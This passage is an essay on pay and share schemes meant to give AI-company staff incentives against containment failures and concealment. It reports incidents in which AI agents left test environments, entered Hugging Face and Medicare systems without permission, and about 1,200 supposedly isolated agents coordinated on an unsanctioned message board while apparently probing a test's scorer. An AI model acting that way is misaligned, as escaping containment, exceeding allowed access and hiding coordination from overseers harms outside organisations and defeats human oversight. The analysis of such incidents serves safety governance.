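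One critic of the post replied that a company would lose its lead by pausing and would pay people to do nothing, while its competitors trained new researchers or used AI to replace them. Protecting pay therefore makes the most sense for a short pause, or when competitors have agreed to pause too, which the post also recommends.

The protection could also reward carelessness. If a team causes a pause by letting a model escape from a test, a company that guarantees everyone's shares would protect that team too. The company could exclude anyone it found at fault, but staff might then hide problems that could lead to a pause.

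### Capping returns

In 2019 OpenAI announced a structure that capped how much investors and employees could earn, with any excess going to the non-profit that controlled the company. One aim was to make both groups less likely to put profit before safety. In late 2024 it announced plans to overhaul this structure, reportedly including removing the caps on investors' returns.

In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss argues that a cap can even turn shareholders against safety. In his example, two people each own half of a start-up worth $100 million on average. The company is considering a safety feature that is equally likely to raise its value to $120 million or lower it to $90 million. The feature would add $5 million to the company's value on average, so an uncapped owner would expect to gain $2.5 million and would support it.

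The table shows the outcome for an owner with a cap and adds a risky launch to Weiss's example. The launch has a 95% chance of raising the company's value to $120 million and a 5% chance of making it worthless.

| Cap on the owner's payout | Average gain from the safety feature | Average gain from the risky launch |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $2.5 million | $7 million |
| $50 million | −$2.5 million | −$2.5 million |
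| $5 million | 0 | −$0.25 million |

A $50 million cap makes the owner oppose the risky launch but also the safety feature, because the owner bears the loss if the company's value falls and gains nothing if it rises. The $5 million cap seems to give the owner the best incentives. The owner still loses from the risky launch, and Weiss notes that even a slight concern for society would lead the owner to support the safety feature. But such a low cap would make it hard to attract investors and staff.

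A cap also affects only people who profit through their shares. Deals involving corporate investors accounted for nearly 90% of the money invested in generative AI start-ups in the first nine and a half months of 2023. These investors often want early access to technology or new customers for their own products. In a survey of 79 corporate investment arms that Weiss cites, only 11% put financial returns first. This objection is weaker for ordinary employees, who profit mostly from shares and salaries.

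### A reserve for risky models

A former investment-bank trader has proposed that AI developers hold money in reserve, as banks do, in proportion to the risk that their models act against people's intentions. The reserve would be 1 to 3% of revenue for a specialised model whose outputs the company can verify, 5 to 10% for a general model that has passed outside tests, and 20 to 35% or more for a very capable model whose reasoning nobody can check.

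The reserve would affect staff through the share price. Suppose a developer with $40 billion of revenue has to raise its reserve from 10% to 30% of revenue, an increase of $8 billion. If shareholders want a return 10 percentage points higher than the reserve earns, the extra money costs them $800 million a year. If investors value the company at 25 times its earnings, its value falls by $20 billion. If the company was worth $1.1 trillion, its shares fall by about 1.8%, and an engineer with $5 million of shares loses about $91,000.

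The effect is useful because it occurs even without an accident. But nobody can reliably measure how likely a model is to act against people's intentions, and developers would argue for a lower reserve. The money could compensate the victims of a limited accident but not those of a global catastrophe.

A reserve based on revenue also leaves out models that the company is still testing, because tests bring in no revenue. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

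### An illustrative share pool

A pay scheme could target such failures directly. The one below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It covers the 200 people who run and test a developer's agents, including the executives in charge, and it has five rules:

- **Awards:** each person gets $1.5 million of new shares a year, which vest in equal parts over four years. Just after an annual award, someone who has been there for several years has $3.75 million of unvested shares, if the share price hasn't changed.
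- **Failures:** a containment failure occurs when an agent leaves its test environment or enters an outside system without permission.
- **Multiplier:** the company multiplies everyone's unvested shares by 0.9 if the agent touches nothing outside, by 0.7 if it enters an outside system, and by 0.4 if it attacks one or reaches sensitive data.
- **Confirmation:** an outside assessor, whom the board's safety committee appoints for a fixed term, decides whether a failure took place and which multiplier applies. The board can waive a cut only by giving written reasons.
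- **Late discoveries:** the cut applies to people who were in the group when the failure happened, even if the company discovers it years later.

Suppose the engineer in charge of a test gets $200,000 in cash for finishing on time. Skipping a check on whether the agents can reach the internet would let her meet the deadline but raise the chance of a serious failure by 10 percentage points. A failure would cost her 60% of $3.75 million, or $2.25 million. If the company discovers every failure, skipping the check would cost her an average of $225,000, so she runs it. If the cut applied only to that year's award, skipping the check would cost her an average of $90,000, so she would skip it.

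### The two incidents

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the attack of July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. The bonus pool would easily reflect this failure, because OpenAI knew about it long before the next annual awards. The multiplier for an attack on another company is 0.4.

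Deciding who should pay is harder. METR's investigation, published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. The pool can therefore charge only the people who decided how to isolate and monitor the agents.

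The multiplier takes 60% of the careless person's unvested shares, unlike a fixed deduction from a shared bonus pool, but it also takes 60% of the unvested shares of up to 199 colleagues who may have done nothing wrong. A fairer version would name the person responsible for each test before it begins. That person and the executive who approved the test would lose the full 60%, and everyone else would lose 10%.

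In the other incident, in June, OpenAI's agents accessed Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of it only in August. The assessor would have to establish whether the agents had reached sensitive data, because that would determine whether the multiplier was 0.7 or 0.4. The roughly two-month delay wouldn't matter much, because the shares vest over four years. If OpenAI had taken two years to discover the access, half of that year's award would already have vested.

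The scheme would probably have reached both failures in time, but that is weak evidence that it would reach most failures, because both were discovered and nobody knows how many others remain hidden.

### Why penalties can discourage reporting

Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents of their own. A scheme that cut pay for every disclosed failure would penalise Anthropic's staff four times, while staff at a company that had the same failures but never looked for them would lose no pay.

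One remedy is to give people full credit for reporting a failure promptly, so that they lose nothing. Suppose the team in the illustration has a 30% chance of a serious failure each year. It finds 90% of failures if it searches hard and 30% if it barely searches. Outsiders later expose half of the failures it misses. The table shows the average loss for each person with $3.75 million of unvested shares, assuming the team reports everything it finds.

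| Cut if the team reports a failure promptly | Yearly loss if it searches hard | Yearly loss if it barely searches | Cost of skipping the internet check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, the same as if outsiders expose it | $641,000 | $439,000 | $146,000 |
| None (full credit) | $34,000 | $236,000 | $11,000 |
| 25% (partial credit) | $287,000 | $321,000 | $96,000 |

(The last column assumes that the team searches in whichever way costs it less.)

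Without credit, each person saves about $200,000 a year by barely searching. The company then misses more failures, and the average cost of skipping the internet check falls from $225,000 to $146,000, which is no longer enough to deter the engineer. Full credit makes it worthwhile to search thoroughly, but it almost removes the penalty for carelessness. Partial credit also encourages searching, but it doesn't deter the engineer either.

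The team might also hide the failures it finds. Without credit, reporting a failure costs each person $2.25 million, while hiding it costs an average of $1.13 million because outsiders expose only half of hidden failures. Partial credit lowers the cost of reporting to $0.94 million, slightly less than the cost of hiding. If outsiders exposed only 20% of hidden failures, hiding one would cost an average of $0.45 million, and reporting would cost more even with partial credit.

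A better scheme would give full credit for reporting the failure but penalise skipped checks separately. Suppose the assessor inspects one test in five at random, and anyone found to have skipped a required check loses that year's award of $1.5 million. Skipping the check then costs the engineer $300,000 on average, more than the $200,000 she gains. She may still want to hide a failure that would reveal the skipped check, but her colleagues lose nothing by reporting it and risk a large cut if they help her hide it.

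The EU code requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. If the pool used the same deadline for credit, OpenAI could have earned full credit for the Hugging Face attack by reporting it by 25 July, nine days after the victim had disclosed it. Limiting the credit to failures that the team finds before outsiders do would prevent this. Under that limit, OpenAI's staff could still earn full credit for the Medicare access, which they took about two months to notice, if they found it themselves and then reported it promptly.

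The company could give less credit for reporting older failures, to encourage staff to search earlier. But if hidden failures had an even chance of being exposed, staff who found one late would do better to hide it when reporting it would cut their pay by more than 30%.

Laws that require companies to report incidents would help by adding a penalty for hiding them. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticises Anthropic for circulating a draft federal bill that would stop American states from requiring such reports. Under the EU code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a pay scheme with full credit would follow the same principle.

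Staff also have to believe that they can report a problem without losing their jobs. In October 2026 three researchers said that OpenAI had fired them, and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work", according to the Los Angeles Times. Their account doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed them. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026) argues that the firings show the risks of leaving safety to the companies. An employee who expects to be fired for reporting a failure also expects to lose her unvested shares, so a promise of full credit would be worth nothing to her. The company could let staff report directly to the outside assessor, who would keep a dated record. It could also let anyone it dismissed after a report keep their shares unless the assessor found them at fault.
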